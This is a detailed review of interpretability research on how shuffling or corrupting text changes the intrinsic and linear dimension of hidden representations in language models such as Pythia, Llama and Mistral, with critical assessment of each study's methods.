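Pythia-160M is an exception because a few entries in its vectors, which researchers call rogue dimensions, are far larger than the rest. These entries can account for nearly all of a cloud's variance, so linear dimension can be very sensitive to them. In this model's middle layers, fewer than 50 components explained 99% of the variance on shuffled text. Raising the threshold to 99.9% reduced the problem, but Lee and colleagues kept 99% so that all the models would be comparable. The 70M model has the same problem to a lesser extent.

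They also tried another linear measure, the participation ratio, and rejected it. If λ_i is the variance along the i-th principal component, the participation ratio is

(Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i².

This estimate of linear dimension equals the number of components when all have the same variance, and approaches 1 when a single component dominates. In the language models, it was lower than the intrinsic dimension. That should be impossible for a true linear dimension, because a flat space must have at least as many dimensions as the cloud of points it contains. The components counted by this estimate explained only 60% to 80% of the variance.

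### Wider models

Both dimensions might simply reflect the length of a model's vectors. Lee and colleagues tested this by fitting straight lines to the average dimension of the seven Pythia models against their vector length. At a coupling factor of 1, the linear dimension rose by about 460 for every 1,000 entries added on coherent text and by about 620 on shuffled text. The fits had correlations above 0.99. On the Pile, the increase was about 810, so the vectors came close to filling the available space.

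Intrinsic dimension rose by 2.3 for every 1,000 additional vector entries on coherent text and by 1.1 on shuffled text. Lee and colleagues conclude that it hardly depends on vector length, but the slopes look small partly because vector lengths run into the thousands. From the narrowest Pythia model, with 128 entries per vector, to the widest, with 5,120, the coherent slope adds about 11 dimensions, which is noticeable when the total is in the tens. The coherent trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The shuffled trends were significant (p between 0.013 and 0.016), although they write in the main text that none of the intrinsic dimension fits on the artificial sentences was significant. On the Pile, the trend was also significant, at 1.7 per 1,000 entries.

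Intrinsic dimension grows far more slowly than vector length. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) supports this with other models and tasks, reporting intrinsic dimensions between about 5 and 38 for models with 768 to 4,096 entries per vector. Wider Pythia models also have more parameters and predict better, so the small increase could come from width, parameter count or better prediction.

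### The gap grows with sentence length

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with sentences of 5, 8, 11, 15 and 17 words. The shortest describe a person acting on an animal, as in "The teacher feeds the dog". Longer ones add adjectives, and those with 15 or more words also add a second action. Both dimensions rise with sentence length and level off at around 11 words. The gap in intrinsic dimension between coherent and shuffled text is close to zero at 5 words and increases with length up to 17 words.

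They interpret this to mean that the representation of a short phrase is about as complex as that of an unordered set of its words. Someone who reads "dog the feeds teacher the" can still guess what happened. In a 17-word sentence, word order determines which adjectives describe which noun and who acts on whom, so shuffling disrupts much more.

The five templates have 3, 6, 9, 11 and 13 variable slots, so longer sentences also involve more choices and, eventually, more complex grammar. Padding short sentences with fixed words would show whether length alone has an effect.

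For eight-word sentences, the correlations suggest four datasets, from two coupling factors. In seven of the nine models, the compressed size had a correlation of 1.00 with linear dimension and 0.40 with intrinsic dimension. No possible ranking of the datasets produces both values if shuffling raised the linear dimension and lowered the average intrinsic dimension at both coupling factors. If shuffling raised the linear dimension at both, it must also have raised the intrinsic dimension at one of them. This was more likely the higher coupling factor, because coherent text with few free choices already has a low dimension. The collapse therefore seems to occur only when sentences have enough variety as well as enough words.

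A researcher who shuffled five-word phrases might therefore find no flattening, even in a model that shows it clearly at 17 words. Many test sentences in linguistics are about five words long, so a null result on them would be weak evidence against the effect. Gaps measured at different lengths are also not directly comparable. The 20-token sequences that Cheng and colleagues used are slightly longer than the longest artificial sentences, in a range where the gap is already clear, but the artificial sentences are too short to show whether it keeps growing over hundreds of words.

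### When the gap appears during training

Lee and colleagues followed three Pythia models (410M, 1.4B and 6.9B) through training. The intrinsic dimension drops sharply before step 1,000, then rises much more in some layers than in others. At about the same time, the models' scores start to improve on seven standard tests, from predicting the last word of a passage to answering school science questions. Lee and colleagues cite a similar drop and recovery in BERT, a model that learns to fill in missing words, around the time it acquires grammar.

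The drop also occurs on shuffled text, so it has no special connection with meaning. Coherent and shuffled text differ in how the coupling factor affects their intrinsic dimension. Early in training, the effect is clear for both. It remains clear throughout training for coherent text, but for shuffled text the difference between coupling factors 1 and 4 becomes small at around step 1,000 and stays small. Lee and colleagues use this narrowing to date the shuffling feature collapse. The difference between coupling factors is closely related to the gap between coherent and shuffled text, but is a slightly different quantity.

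They infer that an untrained network already preserves the variety of its input because of how it is built. Training then replaces this with features that depend on meaning, which shuffled text has few of. Linear dimension, by contrast, follows the compressed size from the start, stops following it in many layers between about steps 100 and 1,000, and follows it again by the end of training.

The date of the collapse is approximate. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) explains that the public Pythia checkpoints are spaced logarithmically up to step 512 and then come every 1,000 steps. A change that first appears at step 1,000 could have happened at any point after step 512, and one that happened soon after step 1,000 would not appear until step 2,000. Cheng and colleagues list checkpoints for natural text that skip from step 512 to step 4,000, so these can't date the collapse more precisely.

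Much else changes in the same period. Pythia's learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, rises gradually over the first 1,430 steps (*Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, 2026). *Learning to Read Out* examines how the output layer, which turns the final vector into predictions, changes around step 1,000. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) ranks the scores that Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B give to possible next tokens and fits a curve to their decline. The curve fits poorly at step 64 but almost perfectly by step 512, and its shape is close to final by step 8,000.

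Other measures of geometry also change during training, so the transition is probably not an artifact of TwoNN. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) found that the correlation dimension, a related measure, dropped sharply in Pythia-1.4B, recovered, and then declined late in training. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found three phases in the geometry of Pythia and OLMo models, with the same pattern at different network depths.

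A network's architecture cannot produce the collapse by itself, since the collapse is absent at the start of training. The collapse also can't be a late refinement that depends on good test scores, because it appears when those scores have barely started to rise.

But the timing can't show that learning to process meaning causes the collapse, or that the collapse improves the models' test scores. Some other early change, such as learning which words tend to come next, could cause both the collapse and the rise in scores. The agreement between the three model sizes is weaker evidence than it appears, because all Pythia models are trained on the same data in the same order. If an event in the training schedule caused both changes, they would coincide in every size. A stronger test would be to train models with different data or a different warm-up and check whether the collapse still coincides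 with the rise in test scores.

### An explanation from predictive learning

Lee and colleagues use research on simpler networks to explain why the two dimensions move in opposite directions. In *Predictive learning as a network mechanism for extracting low-dimensional latent space representations*, Recanatesi, Farrell and colleagues (2021) studied what happens inside a network that learns to predict its next observation.

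Their simplest example is a card game. A player moves around a five-by-five grid, where each square has its own five cards, dealt at random from a deck of 40. The network receives the current cards and the next move (north, south, east, west or stay) and has to predict the cards on the next square. After training, its hidden layer contains a recognisable map of the grid, even though the cards contain no information about the grid and the network could have succeeded by memorising the outcomes of all 125 pairs of square and move.

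The map forms because different routes lead to the same prediction. Suppose square s′ lies just north of square s. Moving north from s and staying put on s′ should both lead the network to predict the cards on s′. The hidden layer adds one vector for the square to another for the move, so if the network represents the two cases identically, then

w_s + w_N = w_s′ + w_0,

where w_s and w_s′ are the vectors for the squares, w_N is the vector for moving north and w_0 is the vector for staying. Rearranging gives w_s′ − w_s = w_N − w_0. The right-hand side is the same for every square, so each step north is the same displacement inside the network, and the squares fall into a grid. A network could represent the two cases differently and still predict correctly, but in the simulations it did not. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) reports similar order in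 deep linear networks, even though infinitely many disordered solutions would have predicted just as well.

Recanatesi and colleagues then trained a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, to predict what an agent would see as it wandered around an arena with coloured walls. The view depends on three numbers, two for position and one for direction. As the network learned, its linear dimension rose while its intrinsic dimension, if anything, fell. By the end, the linear dimension was about 3.5 times the intrinsic dimension. They attribute this gap to two demands on the network. It has to encode many different views, which spreads the whole cloud over many axes, and capture the few variables behind them, which keeps the cloud simple locally.

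Lee and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models. Their argument has four steps:

1. To predict the next word, a model has to encode the many combinations of words it might read, which raises the linear dimension.
2. It also extracts underlying features, such as who did what to whom, because they help with prediction. The number of these features determines the intrinsic dimension.
3. Shuffling creates more varied word combinations, so the linear dimension rises.
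4. Shuffling destroys the meaning of the sentence, leaving the model fewer features to extract, so the intrinsic dimension falls.

The changes in dimension in steps 3 and 4 match the measurements, but the experiments do not test step 2. Lee and colleagues did not identify the features that make up a language model's intrinsic dimension, or show that the model forms them because they improve its predictions. Recanatesi and colleagues left text to future work. A language model receives only words, with nothing equivalent to the player's moves. When Recanatesi and colleagues withheld the moves in the card game, the network still formed a map, but it was distorted.

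The analogy has a more serious problem. In the arena, extracting the underlying variables was associated with a lower intrinsic dimension. Recanatesi and colleagues also trained 50 networks to predict the next view and 50 to reproduce the current one, and those that only reproduced it had the higher intrinsic dimension. By that logic, a language model that fails to find structure in shuffled text should show a higher intrinsic dimension, not a lower one.

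The two results are compatible if the networks fail in different ways. A network that reproduces its input has to keep every detail, so without an orderly map its point cloud becomes locally rough, which raises the estimate. A language model that cannot interpret a jumbled sentence may instead discard most of the differences between jumbled sentences, which would lower the estimate. This explanation is plausible, but it adds an assumption that the arena experiments do not support.

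The two studies also measured linear dimension differently, so the rise in the arena and the rise on shuffled text are rises in different quantities. Recanatesi and colleagues used the participation ratio, which Lee and colleagues found uninterpretable in language models.

Researchers could use text to repeat the comparison between predicting and reproducing. They would train two transformers of the same design on the same corpus, one to predict the next token and the other to reproduce the current one. If predictive learning causes the collapse, shuffling should lower the intrinsic dimension much more in the model trained to predict than in the other.

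## Inside a single prompt, shuffling raises the peak

When researchers compare the tokens of one long prompt, shuffling makes the peak taller, though the peak stays in the early to middle layers. This result first appeared in January 2025 in *The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*. Viswanathan and colleagues revised and retitled the study, and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

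### Block shuffling at six levels

Viswanathan and colleagues started from a small public sample of the Pile and kept the 2,244 texts that had at least 1,024 tokens when tokenized for each of their four models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, OPT-6.7B and a version of Pythia-6.9B trained on the deduplicated Pile. They cut every text to 1,024 tokens so that differences in length could not affect the estimates.

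To control the amount of disorder, they divided a prompt into equal blocks and shuffled the blocks, but kept the token order within each block. At level S, each block has 1,024 / 4^S tokens.

| Level S | Blocks | Tokens per block | Neighbouring pairs at block boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,024 | 0 of 1,023 |
| 1 | 4 | 256 | 3 |
| 2 | 16 | 64 | 15 |
| 3 | 64 | 16 | 63 |
| 4 | 256 | 4 | 255 |
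| 5 | 1,024 | 1 | 1,023 |

Viswanathan and colleagues ran one scientific text, prompt number 3218, through Llama at all six levels of shuffling, and the peak grew with the degree of shuffling. Averaged over all 2,244 prompts, the fully shuffled versions also had a higher peak than the originals. The evidence that the rise is gradual is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect, because the intermediate levels come from a single prompt. For six other prompts, they averaged 20 random orders each in Llama, Mistral and Pythia and found similar behaviour, so the rise doesn't depend on one particular random order.

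Two other estimators gave the same pattern in Llama. Expected simplex skewness (ESS) estimates the dimension from the shape that a point's neighbours form around their centre, and the tight local estimator (TLE) uses all the distances within a small neighbourhood. Like GRIDE, both assume that the points are spread evenly over short distances. A separate check suggested that the density around a typical token is roughly constant out to about its 20th neighbour, much further than the fourth neighbour used in the main results.

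Viswanathan and colleagues also plotted the ratios of second to first neighbour distances, which fell on the straight line that TwoNN predicts. The same plot for the fourth and second neighbours curved, and they concluded that this case needs a more sophisticated test. But GRIDE's formula for those neighbours is not a simple power law, so the plot should curve even if every assumption holds.

Only OPT adds position vectors to its input, so in the prompt-level comparison, a shuffled prompt enters the first layer of the other three models as exactly the same set of points as the original. Shuffling also preserves word frequencies and repeated words. Any difference in dimension in those three models must therefore develop inside the network, as attention combines each token with the ones before it.

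To see how much meaning each level of shuffling removes, Viswanathan and colleagues compared 50 shuffled prompts with their originals using two standard text-similarity scores. BLEU, which counts the short runs of words two texts share, was 0.99 at level 1, 0.86 at level 3, 0.42 at level 4 and 0.03 at level 5. BERTScore, which compares the words' vectors in a separate language model, fell more evenly, from 0.90 at level 1 to 0.86, 0.81 and 0.76 at levels 3, 4 and 5.

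These scores confirm that disorder increases with each level, but they measure meaning only roughly. BLEU mostly reflects block size, because a block of 16 tokens keeps most short runs intact. BERTScore stays fairly high even for a full shuffle, presumably because every word still has an exact match in the original text.

Independent work on whole books also found that shuffling raises the dimension. In *Correlation Dimension of Natural Language in a Statistical Manifold*, Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2024) treated the next-word probabilities from GPT-2 XL at each position in a book as a point. They estimated the dimension of these points from how quickly the number of pairs within a given distance grows as that distance increases. English books had an average dimension of about 6.4 in their original order and 13.0 after shuffling.

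Shuffling can raise a prompt's intrinsic dimension while flattening another measure of its geometry. In *Probing Geometry of Next Token Prediction Using Cumulant Expansion*, Viswanathan and Park (2025) returned to prompt 3218 and described how the scores for possible next tokens deviate from their centre at each layer. They used cumulants, a series of numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. In the original prompt, the higher cumulants grew through the middle layers, levelled off and dipped slightly near the end. In the shuffled prompt, they stayed close to zero.

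### Replacing words instead of moving them

Viswanathan and colleagues tested random word replacement, which keeps the word order, on Wikipedia text using only the Llama model and three GRIDE scales. The intrinsic dimension, averaged over all layers, rose with each increase in the share of words replaced, from 10% to 100%. The shift was already visible at 10%, and the rise usually levelled off at around 40% to 60%. The largest gaps were in roughly layers 3 to 9 and 19 to 29, so the effect extends well beyond the main peak.

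The test shows that the dimension responds to fairly light damage to the text, but it doesn't isolate meaning as well as Viswanathan and colleagues suggest. They write that the replacements keep the sentence structure intact, yet they describe choosing unrelated words, not words of the same part of speech. Replacing "slept" with "Oslo" breaks the grammar as well as the sense. When every word is replaced, none of the original word order remains.

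Replacing words with random ones also removes repetition, because ordinary text often repeats "the" and the words of its topic, while random words rarely recur. Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, found that prompt-level dimension tends to be higher in texts with a varied vocabulary and lower in texts whose neighbouring sentences share words. They mainly used a different estimator, persistent homology dimension, which is based on how the length of the shortest network connecting the points grows as points are added.

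One of their experiments comes close to isolating repetition. They replaced a fifth of the letters in each text with lookalike characters, either independently each time, which breaks up repeated words, or in the same way for every occurrence of a word, which preserves them. With Google's Gemma-2-2B, the median dimension was 8.69 for the original texts, 8.90 with repeats preserved and 9.47 without. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the values were 8.11, 8.87 and 9.83. Some of the rise under random replacement may therefore come from lost repetition. That explanation doesn't apply to shuffling, because shuffling keeps every word.

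In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeat the replacement result in a smaller experiment on an older model, GPT-2. They damaged Wikipedia passages in six ways and used TwoNN to measure the change in intrinsic dimension. At higher rates of damage, replacing tokens at random raised the dimension more than the other five treatments, which included shuffling tokens within a window. Each point cloud contains individual tokens from a batch of passages, so the design falls between the prompt-level and corpus-level ones.

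### The same prompts give both results

The five-model study by Cheng and colleagues used different texts and a different kind of shuffling, and either difference might have explained the opposite result. Viswanathan and colleagues ruled out both by building a corpus-level cloud from their own 2,244 prompts. They took a 20-token window starting at position 512 of each prompt, shuffled the tokens inside the window, and collected the vector at its final token. With Llama, the shuffled windows had a less prominent peak than the originals.

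Both results therefore hold in one model reading text from one source. The corpus-level evidence lacked a test of within-sequence shuffling on natural text, and this check provides one. Each window keeps all its words but the peak still shrinks, so losing the word order is enough to lower it, as in the artificial sentences of Lee and colleagues.

Viswanathan and colleagues also drew two-dimensional maps of the vectors at layer 11 using t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together. Shuffled and original text formed separate groups in both kinds of cloud. Llama evidently puts disordered text in a different region of its representation space, so the shuffled cloud is not just a squeezed or stretched copy of the original. The maps can't show why the dimension rises in one case and falls in the other.

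### Why the direction changes

Viswanathan and colleagues explain both results in terms of shared meaning. They argue that tokens within a prompt occupy fewer dimensions when they share meaning, so destroying the meaning raises the estimated dimension. For the corpus-level cloud, they write that the final tokens of shuffled sequences are less likely to share meaning, which lowers the dimension.

Taken literally, these explanations contradict each other, because a loss of shared meaning cannot by itself both raise and lower the dimension. Viswanathan and colleagues also note that corpus-level clouds typically have a dimension of around 40 and prompt-level clouds around 10. They attribute the difference to the weak connection in meaning between separate texts, which fits their explanation for single prompts but not the one for shuffled corpora.

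The account becomes consistent if shuffling a corpus removes the meaning that distinguishes one text from another. The final tokens of unrelated texts share little meaning even in the original order, but each coherent text has its own content, which makes its vector differ from the others in many ways. Inside a single text, all the tokens share the same content, which makes them more alike.

As an invented example, suppose a layer represents only four things at each position: the kind of word there, the kind of word before it, the gist of the text and the writer's attitude. Suppose also that grammar links neighbouring words in coherent text so closely that one number describes both kinds of word. The gist and attitude stay the same throughout a text but differ between texts. In shuffled text, the two kinds of word vary independently, and the model can't infer the gist or attitude, so both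 stay at a default value.

| Illustrative cloud | Dimensions in coherent text | Dimensions in shuffled text |
|---|---|---|
| All positions in one prompt | 1 (the linked word kinds) | 2 (two separate word kinds) |
| Final positions of many texts | 3 (the linked word kinds, gist and attitude) | 2 (two separate word kinds) |

Shuffling has the same two effects on the model in both rows. It makes neighbouring words independent, which adds a dimension, and it hides the gist and attitude, which removes two dimensions if they vary. The gist and attitude don't vary within a single prompt, so hiding them removes no dimensions there.

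The real estimates fit this pattern in one respect, because shuffling brings the two dimensions closer together by lowering the larger, corpus-level one and raising the smaller, prompt-level one. The example may also explain why Lee and colleagues found almost no corpus-level gap with five-word sentences, which have little gist to lose. This is still an interpretation, because nobody has identified the features that make up either dimension in a real model.

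Viswanathan and colleagues cite *Unsupervised detection of semantic correlations in big data* (Acevedo, Rodriguez and Laio, 2024) for the idea that shared meaning lowers dimension. That paper measured a different kind of cloud, in which each point is a whole text. Acevedo and colleagues joined the vectors of all the tokens in a text into one long list and kept only the sign of each number. They estimated the dimension of the cloud formed by several thousand Wikipedia texts in Pythia-410M.

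In the last layer, the dimension per number fell steadily as the texts got longer, which means later passages added less and less independent information. When Acevedo and colleagues joined 150 tokens of one text to 150 tokens of an unrelated one, the fall stopped at the join. This is good evidence that the parts of a coherent text constrain one another. Acevedo and colleagues did not compare individual tokens or shuffle words, so their result supports the prompt-level explanation only indirectly.

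Sequence length could instead explain the change of direction, because the corpus-level windows have 20 tokens and the prompts have 1,024. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, limited how many preceding tokens a model could use as it processed encyclopedia articles in their normal order. The dimension of its predictions within a text rose from about 3 to about 8 as the limit increased to 32 tokens, then fell to about 6.5 with longer contexts. They suggest that more context first adds variation to what the model picks up, then helps it identify which of that variation is redundant.

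If the layers inside the network behave similarly, context adds dimensions at 20 tokens and removes them at most positions in a long prompt. Losing the use of context might then lower the dimension of short sequences and raise that of long ones, whichever point cloud researchers use. This explanation doesn't fully fit the results, because limiting a model to very little context gives a low dimension within a text, while shuffling books gives a high one.

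Measuring the dimension of a corpus-level cloud of final tokens from full 1,024-token prompts would separate the two explanations. If shuffling still lowered the dimension, the kind of cloud would be responsible, whereas if shuffling raised it, prompt length would be responsible.

### Dimension and surprisal

Viswanathan and colleagues also compared each unshuffled prompt's dimension with its average surprisal, and found that prompts a model predicts poorly have higher-dimensional clouds. The correlation was positive in all four models from the early layers onwards, long before the model makes its prediction. They attribute this early appearance to a correlation above 0.6 between a prompt's dimension in the inner layers and its dimension in the last layer.

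They present this link as consistent with the shuffling result, since shuffled text is harder to predict and has a higher dimension within a prompt. But shuffled text is also harder to predict in the corpus-level experiments, where its dimension is lower. We therefore can't predict whether shuffling raises or lowers the dimension from surprisal alone, without knowing which points are in the cloud.

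Viswanathan and colleagues compared their own correlations for OPT-6.7B with published corpus-level ones. The first two rows below come from a 2023 study by Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni, and the third is the correlation Cheng and colleagues found across five models.

| Cloud | What the correlation compares | Estimator | Spearman correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus-level | Different corpora in OPT | ESS | 0.51 | 0.01 |
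| Corpus-level | Different corpora in OPT | TwoNN | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| Corpus-level | 15 combinations of model and corpus | GRIDE at a larger scale | −0.46 | 0.09 |
| Prompt-level | 2,244 prompts in OPT | TwoNN | 0.69 | < 0.01 |
| Prompt-level | 2,244 prompts in OPT | GRIDE, k = 4 | 0.73 | < 0.01 |

The prompt-level correlations are clearly stronger, but the table doesn't show that surprisal has opposite effects in the two kinds of cloud. Both corpus-level correlations for OPT alone are positive, although the second is too weak to distinguish from chance. The negative correlation pools different models, so it partly measures whether better models have higher peaks. That could be true even if harder texts also have higher peaks within the same model, which is what the positive correlations measure.

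### The argument from softmax

To explain the link, Viswanathan and colleagues follow the last layer's vectors to the model's output. A linear step turns each vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities,

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

The entropy of these probabilities, −Σ p_i log p_i, is the expected surprisal of the next token under the model's own distribution. It is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens are plausible.

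The argument links dimension to surprisal in three stages. First, the linear step from the last layer to the logits should roughly preserve dimension, and in the data the two dimensions have a correlation of 0.98 (on a log scale). Second, the dimension of the logits correlates with average entropy, at 0.6 in Llama. Third, entropy and actual surprisal are nearly equal when averaged over a long prompt. The argument depends most on the second stage, which Viswanathan and colleagues support with a toy case.

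Suppose only n tokens can come next, and the model's predictions are spread evenly over every possible way of dividing the probability among them. The average entropy, in natural logarithms, is then

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) − 1,

which approaches ln n − 0.42 as n grows. These predictions form a cloud of n − 1 dimensions, because the last probability follows from the others. (Viswanathan and colleagues use n itself as the dimension, which makes little difference when n is large.) With 11 possible tokens, the cloud has 10 dimensions and the average entropy is 2.02. With 21 tokens, it has 20 dimensions and the entropy is 2.65. Entropy therefore rises with the logarithm of the dimension.

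The toy case assumes the connection it is meant to explain, because adding a possible token always adds a dimension. In a real model, thousands of tokens can receive some probability while the cloud has only about ten dimensions. Viswanathan and colleagues say the connection may not hold for clouds of other shapes, but they also call it a fundamental property of softmax.

Pedashenko and colleagues reply with three counterexamples to any necessary link:

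- Multiplying every logit by the same number leaves the dimension unchanged. But a very small multiplier makes all tokens almost equally likely, and a very large one gives nearly all the probability to a single token. The entropy can therefore take almost any value at the same dimension.
- Reversing the sign of every vector also preserves the shape of the cloud. With a suitable arrangement of token scores, it changes the predictions from nearly uniform to nearly certain.
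- Thickening a thin surface slightly raises its dimension at once, while the average entropy hardly changes.

The first counterexample is enough to show that softmax alone can't produce the correlation. TwoNN and GRIDE use only ratios of distances, so their estimates don't change after the multiplication. Pedashenko and colleagues accept that training restricts the clouds that real models form, so a correlation could still hold in practice.

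They also found that a text's dimension correlated with its loss, but only weakly once they divided the loss by the text's length. Length can't explain the result of Viswanathan and colleagues, though, because their prompts all have 1,024 tokens and they averaged the surprisal over those tokens. The two studies differ in models, estimators and texts, and any of these could account for the disagreement. The Pile's mixture of code, articles and web pages may also matter. Repetitive text is easy to predict and tends to have a low dimension, so repetition could produce part of the correlation.

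Another result from Viswanathan and colleagues counts against the softmax explanation. They used the tuned lens, which trains a linear translation for each layer so that its vectors can yield a next-token prediction. If higher dimension generally meant higher entropy after softmax, a layer's dimension should correlate positively with the entropy of these intermediate predictions. It did from the early layers in GPT-2 models and from the middle layers in Pythia. But in Llama the correlation was about −0.5 around layer 20, and in OPT it was not positive until the late layers. Yet the dimension of those same layers correlates positively with the surprisal of the final prediction. Viswanathan and colleagues do not explain the negative correlation.

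Experiments that change the text to make it less predictable also give mixed results. Chan and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the tokens in GPT-2's input, choosing substitutes that raised the surprisal as much as possible. These gave an average surprisal of 11.03, compared with 8.52 for random substitutes at the same positions. They also raised the dimension more, which fits the proposed link. But replacing 30% of the characters at random raised the surprisal from 3.92 to 7.21 and lowered the dimension in early layers. Damaged words break into different tokens, so replacing characters changes the points in the cloud as well as their predictability.

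Du and Tanaka-Ishii found a similar exception in text made of ordinary words. They asked GPT-4o to write normal and deliberately incoherent answers to 20 general questions, then measured both with Falcon3-10B. The incoherent answers were harder to predict, with an average perplexity (the exponential of average surprisal) of 13.24 against 10.79, but their dimension was lower, at 3.96 against 5.04. They measured the dimension of the model's predictions, not of its middle layers, but the result shows that a text can become less coherent and more surprising without becoming higher-dimensional.

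## Repetition in other models and with other measures

Researchers have found the peak on ordinary text in far more models than they have tested for flattening on shuffled text. The newer studies, most of them from 2026, add larger models, models with a different internal design, and other ways of measuring how a network responds to disordered text.

### The peak on ordinary text

The closest repetition is *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, from January 2026. Two of its four authors, Emily Cheng and Marco Baroni, also worked on the five-model study. The middle-layer peak appeared in all six of their models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-12B, OLMo-2-13B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-14B), with passages of 100 words instead of 20. Gemma and Qwen are new families for this measurement, and the OLMo model is newer and larger than the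 one in the first study. The researchers also repeated three of the probing tasks (Bigram Shift, Coordination Inversion and Odd Man Out). The results were noisy, but accuracy again tended to be highest within the peak.

In March 2026, Mabrok, who was not connected with the earlier work, repeated the measurement on six smaller models using Wikipedia text and found a middle-layer peak in each (*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*). Mabrok calls this profile an "hourglass", although it is widest in the middle. The table gives the height of the peak as estimated by TwoNN and by an older maximum-likelihood estimator that uses more neighbours.

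| Model | Layers | Entries per vector | Peak, TwoNN | Peak, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 12 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 |
| OPT-125M | 12 | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 48 | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 24 | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 |

Mabrok emphasises how little the TwoNN peak varies between models. Within each family it rises by only 0.4 to 1.4 from the small model to the large one, and with about 1,800 points per cloud, the standard error of each estimate is at least 0.5. But the maximum-likelihood peak rises by about 3 to 4 in every family, which agrees better with the growth Cheng and colleagues saw in larger Pythia models. So whether the peak appears to grow with model size depends partly on the estimator.

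These clouds also differ from those in the shuffling experiments. Mabrok pooled the vectors at every position of many passages, so a point's neighbours can come from the same passage or from another one. Shuffling has opposite effects in those two cases, so we can't predict which way it would move this peak.

The rise also appears in mixture-of-experts models, where each layer contains many small networks and sends each token to only a few of them. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied TwoNN to models with 3.4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The dimension rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle-to-deep part of the network and declined slightly and gradually towards the output. Its lowest value after the rise, usually in the final layer, was still higher than any value in roughly the first third of the network. This profile is closer to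 a plateau than to the hump in the five-model study.

Coherent text does not always produce a clear peak. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) measured intrinsic dimension in 28 models with three estimators, using multiple-choice questions instead of corpus passages. The peak was clear in the output of each layer's multilayer perceptron but much less clear in the residual stream, which the shuffling experiments use. There, the dimension changed more smoothly and often in one direction. Questions from one dataset share a template and all have a letter as the answer, so they may differ in fewer ways than unrelated passages do. The peak appeared only where a model answered well above its baseline accuracy.

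In the largest survey, *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA*, Kim (2026) applied a linear measure to 58 models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. For each layer, Kim counted the principal components needed to reproduce the values inside the multilayer perceptron with an average cosine similarity of 0.99, meaning that the reproduced vectors point in almost the same direction as the originals. In 76% of the models, the middle third of the layers needed a larger share of the available components than the outer thirds. This profile resembles that of intrinsic dimension in many models, but the two measures capture different properties. Llama 3 and Mistral models, for example, are among the exceptions to Kim's pattern even though they have clear peaks in intrinsic dimension.

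### Whether the peak layers matter

*Tracing the complexity profiles* also complements the shuffling experiments by making the grammar of a sentence more complex while changing almost none of its words. It joined four short clauses with either "and" or "that". "The baker is muttering and the pilot is dreaming" reports two separate events, whereas "The baker is muttering that the pilot is dreaming" places one clause inside the other. The nested sentences had higher intrinsic dimension in all six models, with the difference usually starting just before the peak or within it. With only two clauses, the difference was small or absent. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that shuffling has almost no effect on five-word sentences.

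The nested sentences were also harder to predict. In Pythia, for example, the average surprisal per token was 5.14 with "that" and 4.77 with "and". Shuffled text is harder to predict too, yet its corpus-level dimension is lower, so being hard to predict isn't enough to lower the dimension. This weakens the suggestion that shuffling lowers it only because the text is unfamiliar, though a nested sentence is far less strange than a shuffled one.

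Cheng and colleagues had proposed removing layers to test whether the peak contributes to language processing. *Tracing the complexity profiles* reports such a test. The researchers removed one layer at a time and counted how often the model still predicted the same next token. In four of the six models, predictions for the four-clause sentences changed most noticeably when the removed layer was within the peak. Qwen was most sensitive just after the peak, and Gemma late in the peak, where the effect was stronger for the sentences joined with "and". Two other comparisons, one between positions of a relative clause and one between ambiguous and unambiguous sentences, showed no sensitivity around the peak. Removing a layer also removes everything else it does, so the test shows that these layers matter for some sentences but doesn't show that their high dimension is the reason.

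Two studies that used the layer profile to design models also suggest that it reflects something useful. Kim shrank the multilayer perceptrons of four models and retrained them. Keeping more width in the layers that needed more components gave average test scores 0.5 to 2.5 points higher than cutting all layers equally, while the reverse allocation gave the lowest scores. Wang and colleagues gave the higher-dimensional layers fewer but larger experts, with nearly the same amount of computation. Average scores were higher than those of the best uniform design by 0.6 points in the smaller model and 0.9 in the larger one. Neither result explains why shuffling lowers the dimension, since both profiles came from ordinary text.

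### What researchers have tested with shuffled text

The table lists the experiments that compared intrinsic dimension on ordinary text with intrinsic dimension on shuffled or randomised text.

| Study | Models | Text | Disruption | Cloud | Effect on dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B, Mistral-7B | Novels, Wikipedia, the Pile | Corpus-wide shuffling | Corpus-level | Lower |
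| Lee and colleagues | Seven Pythia models (14M to 12B), Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B | Artificial sentences | Within-sequence shuffling | Corpus-level | Lower, except in very short sentences |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 20-token windows from the Pile | Within-sequence shuffling | Corpus-level | Lower |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B | The Pile | Within-sequence shuffling, in blocks or token by token | Prompt-level | Higher |
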